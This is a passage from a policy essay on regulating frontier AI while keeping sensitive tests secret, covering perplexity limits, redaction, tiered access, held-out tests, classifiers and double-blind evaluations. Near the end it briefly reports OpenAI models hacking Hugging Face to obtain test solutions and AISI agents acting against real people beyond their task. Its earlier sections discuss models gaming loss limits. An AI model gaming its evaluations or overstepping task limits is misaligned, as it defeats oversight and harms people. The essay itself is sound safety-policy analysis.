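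A limit of this kind would disclose very little. Suppose a rule prohibited training a model to a log-perplexity below 0.74 until its developer could reliably monitor its behaviour. The text would contain no training method, dangerous task or way around a safeguard. Rivals could learn from OpenAI's scores roughly how much prediction had to improve before models started solving open problems. Pachocki accepted that publishing the scores would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Competitors can't currently place their own models on OpenAI's scale, because each laboratory measures loss on its own data and in its own units. A common limit would require a common test, which would let them make that comparison.

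Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but identified three drawbacks to a limit based on loss.

One is that loss doesn't reflect what a model gains from reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one number. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reported the figures:

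| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that much of the gain between GPT-4o and o3 came from reinforcement learning.

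In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a cap. Among open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity, capability scores rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). A cap would therefore roughly halve the speed of progress at best. Ivanov cautions that the result may not apply to closed models.

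Kaplan also considers the measure easy to game. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the essay, he argues that a developer could change its training to worsen the score without weakening the model, at almost no cost. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z. This model assigns zero probability to every word that contains a Z. Because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, a single Z in the test text makes its perplexity infinite. A rule that prohibits low scores would allow this model, however capable it was.

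An auditor would notice that trick. To catch subtler ones, Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors read the developer's training algorithms and data, and perhaps retrain the model to bring out abilities the developer has hidden. Much of the sensitive detail would therefore move from the rule to the auditors' instructions and files, which a regulator can protect more easily because far fewer people need to read them.

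Kaplan is also concerned that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks may carry a greater risk of unintended behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of environments for this kind of training, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. Larsen and colleagues describe a risk of proliferation, because companies would keep discovering better training algorithms that the limit stopped them from using fully, and someone could leak or steal those algorithms.

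Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be useful as a first standard, if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Kaplan would also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These measures would miss less, but a regulator might want to hide more of their tests. Testers can measure perplexity on ordinary prose, whereas a test of whether a model can evade monitoring may have to include ways of evading it.

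Thresholds based on computing power disclose just as little, but they may miss more models. Faisal reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which puts them below California's threshold.

### Publishing with passages removed

Legislators can also require companies to publish their safety documents but let them remove the sensitive passages. California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice all allow this, on different terms. The table shows the version of RAISE that New York's legislature first passed in June 2025.

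| | Grounds for removing text | Public explanation | Access to the full text |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Trade secrets, the developer's cybersecurity, public safety, national security, or compliance with other laws | The "character and justification" of the redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows | The developer keeps it for five years |
| RAISE, as first passed | Public safety, trade secrets, employees' and customers' privacy, or information that other laws protect | None specified | The developer keeps it while the model is in use and for five years afterwards; state officials can see a copy with only the redactions that federal law requires |
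| EU Code | Keeping safeguards effective, or protecting sensitive commercial information | None specified | The AI Office receives it, with redactions only where national security laws require them; the developer keeps records for at least ten years |

New York has since amended RAISE to follow California's law more closely, so the original terms are more useful as an alternative design than as a guide to what developers will have to do in 2027. The EU Code requires less publication, since developers have to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

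A law could combine California's approach, which explains redactions to the public most fully, with the EU's, which does the most to get the full text to the regulator. SB 53's requirement to keep an unredacted copy for five years achieves little unless an official asks to see it.

In all three, the company is the first to decide what to remove, and it has commercial reasons to remove too much. Anthropic's redactions to METR's assessment raised the same problem.

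A bare redaction can attract attention. If a developer publishes "Our testers got past the model's refusals by [redacted]", readers learn that a method exists and almost nothing else. The developer could more usefully write, "We have removed two pages on getting past refusals because the method also works on other companies' models. An outside evaluator has read them and agrees that the test was adequate." An attacker gains little from the longer version, and other readers learn why the passage is missing and who has checked it.

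### Different details for different readers

Redaction gives everyone the same incomplete document, while tiered access gives readers different amounts of detail depending on their needs and how thoroughly they have been vetted. A prominent example comes from *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, a study of DNA screening that researchers at Microsoft and other organisations published in *Science* in October 2025.

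Researchers tested whether AI tools could redesign a dangerous protein so that DNA companies' screening software would no longer recognise it. Working entirely on computers, they generated more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern and ran them through four screening programs. Some of the programs missed many variants. The researchers warned the software's maintainers, and the updated programs caught about 97% of the variants most likely to keep their original function.

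Other scientists would normally expect to see the data and code behind such a result. But anyone who had the data would know which sequences still got through. The researchers gave the sensitive material to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit organisation in Geneva, which manages access to it:

- IBBIS sorts the data and code into tiers by how hazardous they are, from low-risk summaries to the complete software.
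- Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want the material for.
- Biosecurity experts review the request.
- Successful applicants sign an agreement that restricts how they use and share the material.

The arrangement also allows IBBIS to release material more widely once it is no longer dangerous, and to pass the job to another trusted organisation if it can't continue. Microsoft contributed an endowment to pay for the scheme, which *Science* accepted in place of open data.

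The scheme depends on the reviewers' judgement and the applicants' honesty. Researchers at famous universities can easily prove their affiliation, but capable independent researchers may struggle to, and they are often the ones who find mistakes that insiders miss. Nobody can reliably recall a file from an approved user who breaks the agreement. For the most sensitive AI methods, a regulator could keep the files on its own computers and have approved researchers use them there.

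### One requirement in two texts

The four designs can work together. Suppose a regulator wants to rewrite the invented rule on biological weapons, with its forty-page protocol, so that it can publish as much as possible. The public text might read:

> (1) Before releasing a frontier model, the developer must show that the model does not raise the success rate of people without specialist training by more than 10 percentage points on written laboratory tasks involving harmless organisms. The comparison group may use the internet but no AI model. (2) Each group must have at least 400 people. A developer that plans to release the model's weights must test the model without its safeguards. (3) The developer must follow the testing methods in the confidential annex. Any developer preparing to train a frontier model may obtain the parts it needs from the regulator. (4) The developer must send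 the full results to the regulator and publish them within 30 days. It may remove a passage to prevent misuse or to protect a trade secret, but must state which reason applies and describe the passage in general terms. (5) Researchers may apply to an independent panel to see parts of the annex. The annex expires after twelve months unless the panel agrees to renew it.

The annex would have separate parts for different readers:

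> **Part A** is for developers, auditors and approved researchers. Each volunteer attempts one task of a type described below. Two biologists mark each answer without knowing which group the volunteer was in. **Part B** is for named testers only. The testers retrain the model on the 500 worked examples supplied. They let it attempt each question ten times and give the volunteer the best answer. They then repeat the test using the three methods below for getting past refusals.

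The methods themselves would follow in Part B. The regulator might also keep the actual questions from the developer.

Paragraph 1 is outcome-based, because the developer can meet the limit by filtering its training data, restricting customers or using a method officials haven't thought of. The annex specifies only how to measure the result. Paragraph 4 combines California's public reasons with the EU's practice of giving the regulator the full text, and paragraph 5 borrows from IBBIS.

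The number of volunteers should be public rather than in the annex, because a statistician could spot a number that is too small, and the number would be of no use to an attacker. Suppose the regulator chose 40 people per group instead of 400. If 30% of volunteers succeed without the model and 50% succeed with it, the true uplift is 20 percentage points, twice the limit. With groups of 40, chance alone would bring the measured uplift down to 10 points or less about one time in five, and the model would pass. With groups of 400, that would happen less than once in 500 tests.

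By contrast, an attacker could directly apply methods for getting past refusals, and most members of the public could judge the rule without them. The types of task fall in between, because outside biologists may need to see them to judge whether success with harmless organisms predicts anything about dangerous ones. They are therefore in Part A, which researchers can apply to read.

### What can go wrong, and what would help

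Any confidential text can leak, and the risk grows with the number of readers. If each reader has a one in a thousand chance of leaking the annex in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year is about 26% with 300 readers and about 5% with 50. Putting the most dangerous methods in a separate part with a short list of readers therefore reduces the risk that they leak. The regulator could also give each reader a slightly different copy to help trace a leak.

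Officials also tend to keep too much secret, because they may lose their jobs for releasing something harmful, while few people notice when they withhold something harmless. NRC's *10 CFR 73, Physical Protection of Plants and Materials* mentions that even a guide to the standard format and content of contingency plans is Safeguards Information. Outsiders can't check whether the guide contains details that justify this.

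The law behind Safeguards Information includes some protection against this habit. Congress told the NRC to withhold only the minimum necessary and to report on what it was withholding and why. Participants in NRC hearings can also request protected information, and the presiding official settles any dispute about whether they need it. An AI regulator's panel should likewise be able to overrule the regulator, or at least to publish that it disagreed, because private advice alone wouldn't have much effect on a regulator determined to keep something secret.

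If secrecy has an expiry date, officials have to justify extending it. Executive Order 13526, which President Obama issued in 2009 to govern classified information, told officials to choose a date or event for declassification. The default was usually ten years if they couldn't identify an earlier one. Ten years is far too long for most elicitation methods, which may be in every developer's products within two. But some information stays sensitive for longer, such as a weakness in an open-weight model that people still use, so the panel needs the power to extend secrecy for individual parts of an annex.

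Confidential rules can favour established companies. They already employ people officials have vetted, they comment on drafts, and they know what the test requires years before a new competitor does. Smaller laboratories made a similar complaint about the White House framework. Paragraph 3 of the redrafted rule reduces this advantage by giving the relevant parts of the annex to any developer preparing to train a frontier model. A fake start-up could then apply for a copy, so the regulator would have to vet applicants, and should do so quickly and on published criteria. It could also invite comments from a company that doesn't yet have a frontier model, since established firms have little reason to point out that a test is needlessly expensive.

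A company may also present a trade secret as a danger to the public. The loss curves are an example of closely held information that is sensitive mainly for commercial reasons. Kaplan observed that laboratories rarely share such data, and the drawback Pachocki mentioned was what competitors would learn, not what criminals might do. Both companies published their curves anyway once they thought it would help with safety.

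SB 53 allows redactions for trade secrets as well as public safety, so a developer doesn't need to claim a safety risk to protect a trade secret. But the developer's description of a redaction may still be too vague for readers to tell which reason applies. A stricter rule would require different evidence for each reason. To withhold something as dangerous, the developer would have to tell the regulator who could misuse it and what they could do with it. For a trade secret, the developer would have to show how competitors would benefit from seeing it. Some material would qualify on both grounds. An independent reviewer could check a random sample of the redactions each year.

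These remedies cost money. A panel needs members who understand the tests and don't depend on the industry for their next job, and such people may be scarce. If the annex expires before the regulator can update it, only the public text will remain, so that text should contain a duty the regulator can enforce without the annex.

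## Can compliance be tested without revealing the test?

The redrafted rule on biological weapons makes public what it measures and moves the methods into an annex. Developers can read part of that annex, and a developer that sees the test questions could train its model on them. A regulator can prevent this with a held-out test, in which the developer learns the subject, the format and the result but never sees the questions.

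### Who writes the questions, and who sees them?

SecureBio, the organisation behind the virology test used on OpenAI's o3, writes private biology tests and runs them on models before release. According to its published principles for assessing models, it shares some questions with nobody. It doesn't give developers the answers or marking schemes for its other private questions, and it forbids them to train on any part of a test. It also reports only overall scores, so a developer can't work out which questions its model got wrong.

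SecureBio has never shared some of its questions, and it regularly compares each model's results on those with the model's results on the shared questions. A model that does much better on the shared questions may have seen leaked copies.

Outsiders still learn a fair amount about the tests. SecureBio's report on GPT-5.5, a model from OpenAI that it tested in April 2026, describes four of them:

| Test | What it measures | GPT-5.5's score |
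|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test (322 questions) | Practical virology, especially working out why an experiment failed | 52.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | Methods that any molecular biology laboratory needs | 56.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Practical work with pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse | 64.7% |
| World-Class Biology (96 questions) | Rare knowledge that only a handful of specialists have | 53.2% |

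*2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists all of these except the virology test as non-public. The virology test leaves out overtly hazardous material, so anyone who stole it would get less than the word "virology" suggests.

Scores have risen since April. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) states that an early version of that OpenAI model scored about 61% on the virology test, nearly three times the experts' baseline of 21.6%. OpenAI advised on how to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose the methods. This division of labour suits a held-out test, because the developer knows its model best but has an interest in the result.

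The published scores exclude questions a model refused to answer. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, for example, refused more than 90% of the human pathogen questions but did better than GPT-5.5 on those it answered. A regulator could publish how it treats refusals without revealing any of the questions.

### How much does a verdict reveal?

A regulator could tell developers less than SecureBio does by disclosing only whether the model passed. Because there are only two possible results, each one reveals at most one bit of information about a hidden pass mark, which is enough to answer one yes-or-no question.

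Suppose the pass mark is equally likely to be any of 64 numbers. At best, each verdict halves the number of possibilities:

| Submissions | Pass marks still possible |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64 |
| 1 | 32 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 3 | 8 |
| 6 | 1 |

A developer that submits one model a year would need at least six years to identify the mark, while one that submits a new version every week might need only six weeks. In general, *k* verdicts can distinguish at most 2^*k* possibilities, so the number of submissions matters more than the wording of each verdict.

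These figures are upper limits, because a verdict the developer expected provides less information. If the developer was already 95% sure that its model would pass, the verdict provides only about 0.3 bits on average. A developer that doesn't know its model's score on the hidden questions also can't be sure how close the model came to the pass mark.

Extra submissions also give a dangerous model more chances to pass by luck. If a model that should fail has a 10% chance of passing each attempt, and every attempt uses new questions, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five attempts. The regulator should therefore count attempts, including submissions of slightly altered versions of the same model.

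A limit of one attempt would be too strict. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent OpenAI preliminary findings on 30 October, including a weakness in the safeguards built into one version. OpenAI supplied updated versions on 6 November, and SecureBio delivered its final report a week later, four days before the public release. With only one submission allowed, SecureBio couldn't have checked the repair. A regulator could give detailed feedback on a practice set and save the held-out questions for one or two formal attempts.

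### Turning classified knowledge into a filter

The people who know most about a danger may not be allowed to describe it to the company that has to guard against it. In August 2025 Anthropic described how it had worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency responsible for the American nuclear stockpile, to deal with this problem for nuclear weapons.

NNSA staff spent a year probing Anthropic's Claude models in a secure environment. They then wrote a list of signs that distinguish a worrying conversation about nuclear weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. They kept the list's classification low enough to share it with Anthropic, which used it to build a classifier that sorts conversations into the two groups.

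Neither side could hand over its data to check the result, because the NNSA had to protect classified information and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. Anthropic therefore generated artificial conversations, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. The NNSA checked the classifier's labels for these conversations, and Anthropic refined the classifier in response.

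The classifier detected 94.8% of the worrying prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. It labeled 96.2% of all prompts correctly, so nearly three-quarters of them must have been worrying. If there were roughly 300 prompts, only about 80 were harmless, which is too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 2% of harmless conversations would have about a one in five chance of flagging none of the 80.

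The classifier did produce false alarms once Anthropic began running it on a share of real conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, it flagged some conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic found that another tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together, identified these as harmless. The classifier also flagged deliberately worrying prompts from Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running.

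Anthropic said it would share its approach with other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. A regulator could use the same method for a compulsory safeguard, requiring developers to catch a stated share of dangerous requests while officials keep the reasons for some of the warning signs secret. Developers would still see the list of warning signs, so the method would protect the classified knowledge behind the list better than the list itself.

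### Screening an order against a hidden list

SecureDNA, a free system for screening DNA orders, hides its list of hazards from the companies that use it. Such lists can be hazardous, as the debate over DNA screening showed, and customers want to keep their orders private. In a conventional system, the company either sends the order to whoever holds the list or gets a copy of the list.

Baum, Berlips and colleagues (2024), in *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis*, explain how SecureDNA avoids both:

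1. The DNA company's software cuts the order into short overlapping pieces. It also translates them into the protein fragments they would produce.
2. The software disguises each piece with a random number and sends it to a group of "keyservers".
3. The keyservers use a secret key to turn the disguised piece into a code, without learning what the piece is. Each holds only a share of the key. In one arrangement, any three of five servers can do the work, but two together learn nothing about the key.
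4. The software removes the disguise, which leaves a code that depends only on the piece and the key. It sends this code to the database.
5. The database contains hazards in the same coded form. It looks for exact matches and replies "accepted", "alert" or "denied".
6. The database also sends a signed, dated record of how many pieces it checked and which version of the list it used.

The signed record lets a company prove to a regulator that it screened an order against an up-to-date list, without showing the regulator either the order or the list.

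Each reply reveals a little about the list, just as each verdict reveals a little about a pass mark. SecureDNA deals with this in the same way, by limiting the number of pieces its keyservers will process to what a company could plausibly need for its business.

Baum and colleagues tried the system on about 67 million base pairs (the "letters" of DNA) from real orders in the United States, Europe and China. It denied 0.41% of the genes, and every denied gene was closely related to the hazard it had matched. The trial was not a real test of the list's secrecy, because every hazard in the database was already public. Secrecy would start to matter if scientists added a newly discovered threat without publishing it, which the design would allow.

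AI regulators can't copy the matching step for most purposes. A DNA sequence either contains a listed piece or doesn't, but people can ask a chatbot the same dangerous question in many different ways. The method is much better suited to AI tools that design proteins, because their output can be written as a sequence. Baum and colleagues suggest that providers of these tools log hazardous designs for use in screening.

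### Confirming a warhead without learning its design

Arms inspectors face a similar problem. A country that promises to dismantle a nuclear warhead could present a fake, but it won't let inspectors measure a real one closely enough to learn its design. A zero-knowledge proof is a way to convince someone that a statement is true without telling them anything else. Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a physical version for warheads, which works roughly as follows, according to *ZKPs* (2020), a review of such methods:

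1. The two sides start with a reference warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine.
2. Out of the inspector's sight, the host prepares two identical photographic negatives of the image that radiation would form after passing through a genuine warhead. The host seals them in boxes.
3. The inspector chooses at random which box goes behind the reference warhead and which goes behind the object being checked.
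4. Radiation passes through both objects and adds a positive image to each negative. If an object matches its negative, the two cancel out and the film is an even grey, with no picture to study.

The inspector's random choice makes cheating risky. A host with a fake warhead could prepare one negative to match it, but the inspector has an even chance of placing that negative behind the real warhead, where the mismatch would show. Each repetition with fresh negatives halves the host's chance of escaping detection, so after ten rounds it is 1 in 1,024.

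*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports an experiment that tested key parts of this idea. The researchers compared objects using neutrons and non-electronic detectors, and never acquired data about the objects themselves. However, such systems often need specialised hardware and rely on a limited number of one-time measurements, according to *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025).

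The inspector learns only that two objects match. An AI regulator could use an equivalent check to confirm that the model on sale is the one that passed the test, but the check wouldn't show whether the test was any good.

### Which methods exist for AI?

*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) suggests a closer equivalent for AI, in which a developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a particular model took a specified test and got a stated result, without revealing the model's weights or training data. This would protect the developer's secrets more than the regulator's, because the developer would normally have to run the test itself to produce the proof, and would therefore see the questions.

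In August, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, announced a method that hides the test questions from the developer and the model's weights from the evaluator. Google used it to let outsiders test one of its models. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) sets out the procedure. One side rents a secure enclave, a sealed computing environment whose contents even its host can't read. The host's only special power is to switch the enclave off. The enclave then produces a signed fingerprint of its software, so both sides can check what it will run. The developer uploads the model, the evaluator uploads the questions, and both must approve the code before the test begins.

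OpenMined, the non-profit group that makes the software, describes the evaluation in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. AVERI, an organisation that works on AI auditing, used unreleased prompts from MLCommons, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own. An earlier trial in 2024, by Anthropic and the British institute, used only public material, including the old model GPT-2.

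The 2026 pilot used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small model much less capable than Google's best. It also ran on Google's cloud service, and a regulator that distrusted Google might prefer another company's. The method suits written questions better than hacking tests, which may need a whole simulated network.

| Method | What it hides | Status for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test by an outside body | Questions and answers | In use, by agreement with developers |
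| Classifier built from government knowledge | The classified knowledge behind the warning signs | In use at Anthropic |
| Double-blind test in an enclave | The questions and the model's weights | Piloted in 2026 |
| Matching against a coded list, as in SecureDNA | The list and the item checked | Working for DNA, only a possibility for AI |
| Zero-knowledge proof of a test result | The model's weights | Proposed |

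Developers have taken part in all of these voluntarily so far, and the EU Code doesn't prescribe any of them. The American government has a classified hacking benchmark, but the testing framework that Stanciuc reported on is also voluntary.

### What if the hidden test is a bad one?

If a test is secret, outsiders may not notice for years that it measures the wrong thing. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 included a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons. Reed and colleagues found the results hard to interpret, partly because readers couldn't tell what kinds of task the questions involved. Epoch AI, a research group, similarly found that among developers' biological tests, only question-and-answer benchmarks had clearly interpretable results, usually because readers could look at example questions.

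Reed and colleagues recommend publishing one example question with a sample answer, which keeps most of the benefit of secrecy. A regulator could also publish the number of questions, the subjects they cover, the experts' scores and the marking method.

The number of questions matters because a short test gives an imprecise score. If a model scores 60% on 96 questions, it could easily score anywhere between 50% and 70% on another 96 of the same kind. Repeating the same questions doesn't remove this uncertainty. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives results on SecureBio's human pathogen test, where one percentage point separated the top five models. If the pass mark fell within that point, some of the five would pass and others would fail for no good reason.

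An outside auditor could read all the questions, check the marking and look for errors of this kind. The auditor could compare the test with the shared good practice for evaluations published by NAAIMES (2026), a network of government bodies from nine countries and the EU. SecureDNA shows that outsiders can examine a system without publishing its secrets. Its developers released all their code except the part that builds the hazard database. An independent review, *Analysis of the Security Design, Engineering, and Implementation of the SecureDNA System* (2025), then found a structural weakness in how SecureDNA's servers identify whoever is contacting them. That weakness might have remained if the system had been kept secret and nobody had reviewed it.

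A good audit soon goes out of date because models improve quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that models take only months to saturate tests "intended to be challenging for years". In December, the British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from the institute's hardest simulated network attack. Both OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards switched off, succeeded in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

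A test that goes from impossible to easy within two generations of models can show that a danger has arrived, but not how much worse it gets after that. A regulator would therefore have to keep writing new tests. It could publish the harmless questions from each old test, as many examination boards do, so that outsiders could judge whether the test had been fair.

### How can a developer challenge a test it can't see?

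A developer whose model fails may suspect that some questions were faulty or that the tester made a mistake. In a test of 96 questions, one faulty question can change the score by about a percentage point. But the developer can't show what is wrong with a question without seeing it.

SecureBio's practice partly solves this. It shows developers its reports before publication so they can identify confidential business information for redaction, and it publishes corrections if it finds mistakes. However, developers can't remove unfavourable results, and the published principles don't give them a right to have someone else review the questions. That is reasonable for a voluntary test, but a compulsory test that can delay a release worth billions of dollars needs a proper appeal process.

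The appeal could be confidential. An independent panel would read the disputed questions, the model's answers and the marks, and could order a new test with different questions. The developer could choose an expert from a vetted list to argue its side. The expert would see everything but could tell the developer only whether the test was sound. British courts do something similar in some national security cases, where a "special advocate" sees secret evidence on behalf of a person who isn't allowed to see it.

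Such an expert is a weaker advocate than the developer's own engineers, who might notice at once that the tester had set the model up incorrectly. The regulator could reduce this problem by giving the developer all the technical settings and logs that don't reveal the questions. It could also run a public practice test, so the two sides can settle disagreements about the set-up before the real test.

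The panel's decisions would also reveal information about the test. If the panel told a developer that it had upheld a complaint about three questions on one subject, the developer would learn which subject to concentrate on next time. A verdict of only "upheld" or "rejected", followed by a new test, would reveal much less.

### What if someone attacks the tester?

An organization that holds the secret tests for every frontier model is an obvious target for spies, criminals and dishonest developers. It may also have access to unusually dangerous models, since SecureBio asks developers for versions without safety filters or safety training.

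A test's answer key is worth protecting from the models being tested as well as from people. According to CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, the OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face were trying to get the solutions to their cyber test.

Secure enclaves would help against some of these threats, because the tester would never hold the developer's weights. A regulator could also divide the questions among several organisations so that one theft wouldn't expose them all, and keep a reserve set to replace stolen questions. Using harmless questions in place of dangerous ones, where they measure the same skill, would leave less worth stealing.

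Even a well-funded government tester can have a serious failure. In August the AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken sustained action against real people, outside the limits of their task. The agents had internet access, like the attackers they were imitating. The institute paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains how the institute restricted internet access, began monitoring evaluations as they ran, and reassessed how it designed them. The institute announced on 1 October that it could resume most of its evaluation work.

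A pause of several weeks is manageable while testing is voluntary. If the law required developers to pass a test before release, the pause would delay every developer awaiting a result, so the regulator would need a second approved tester.
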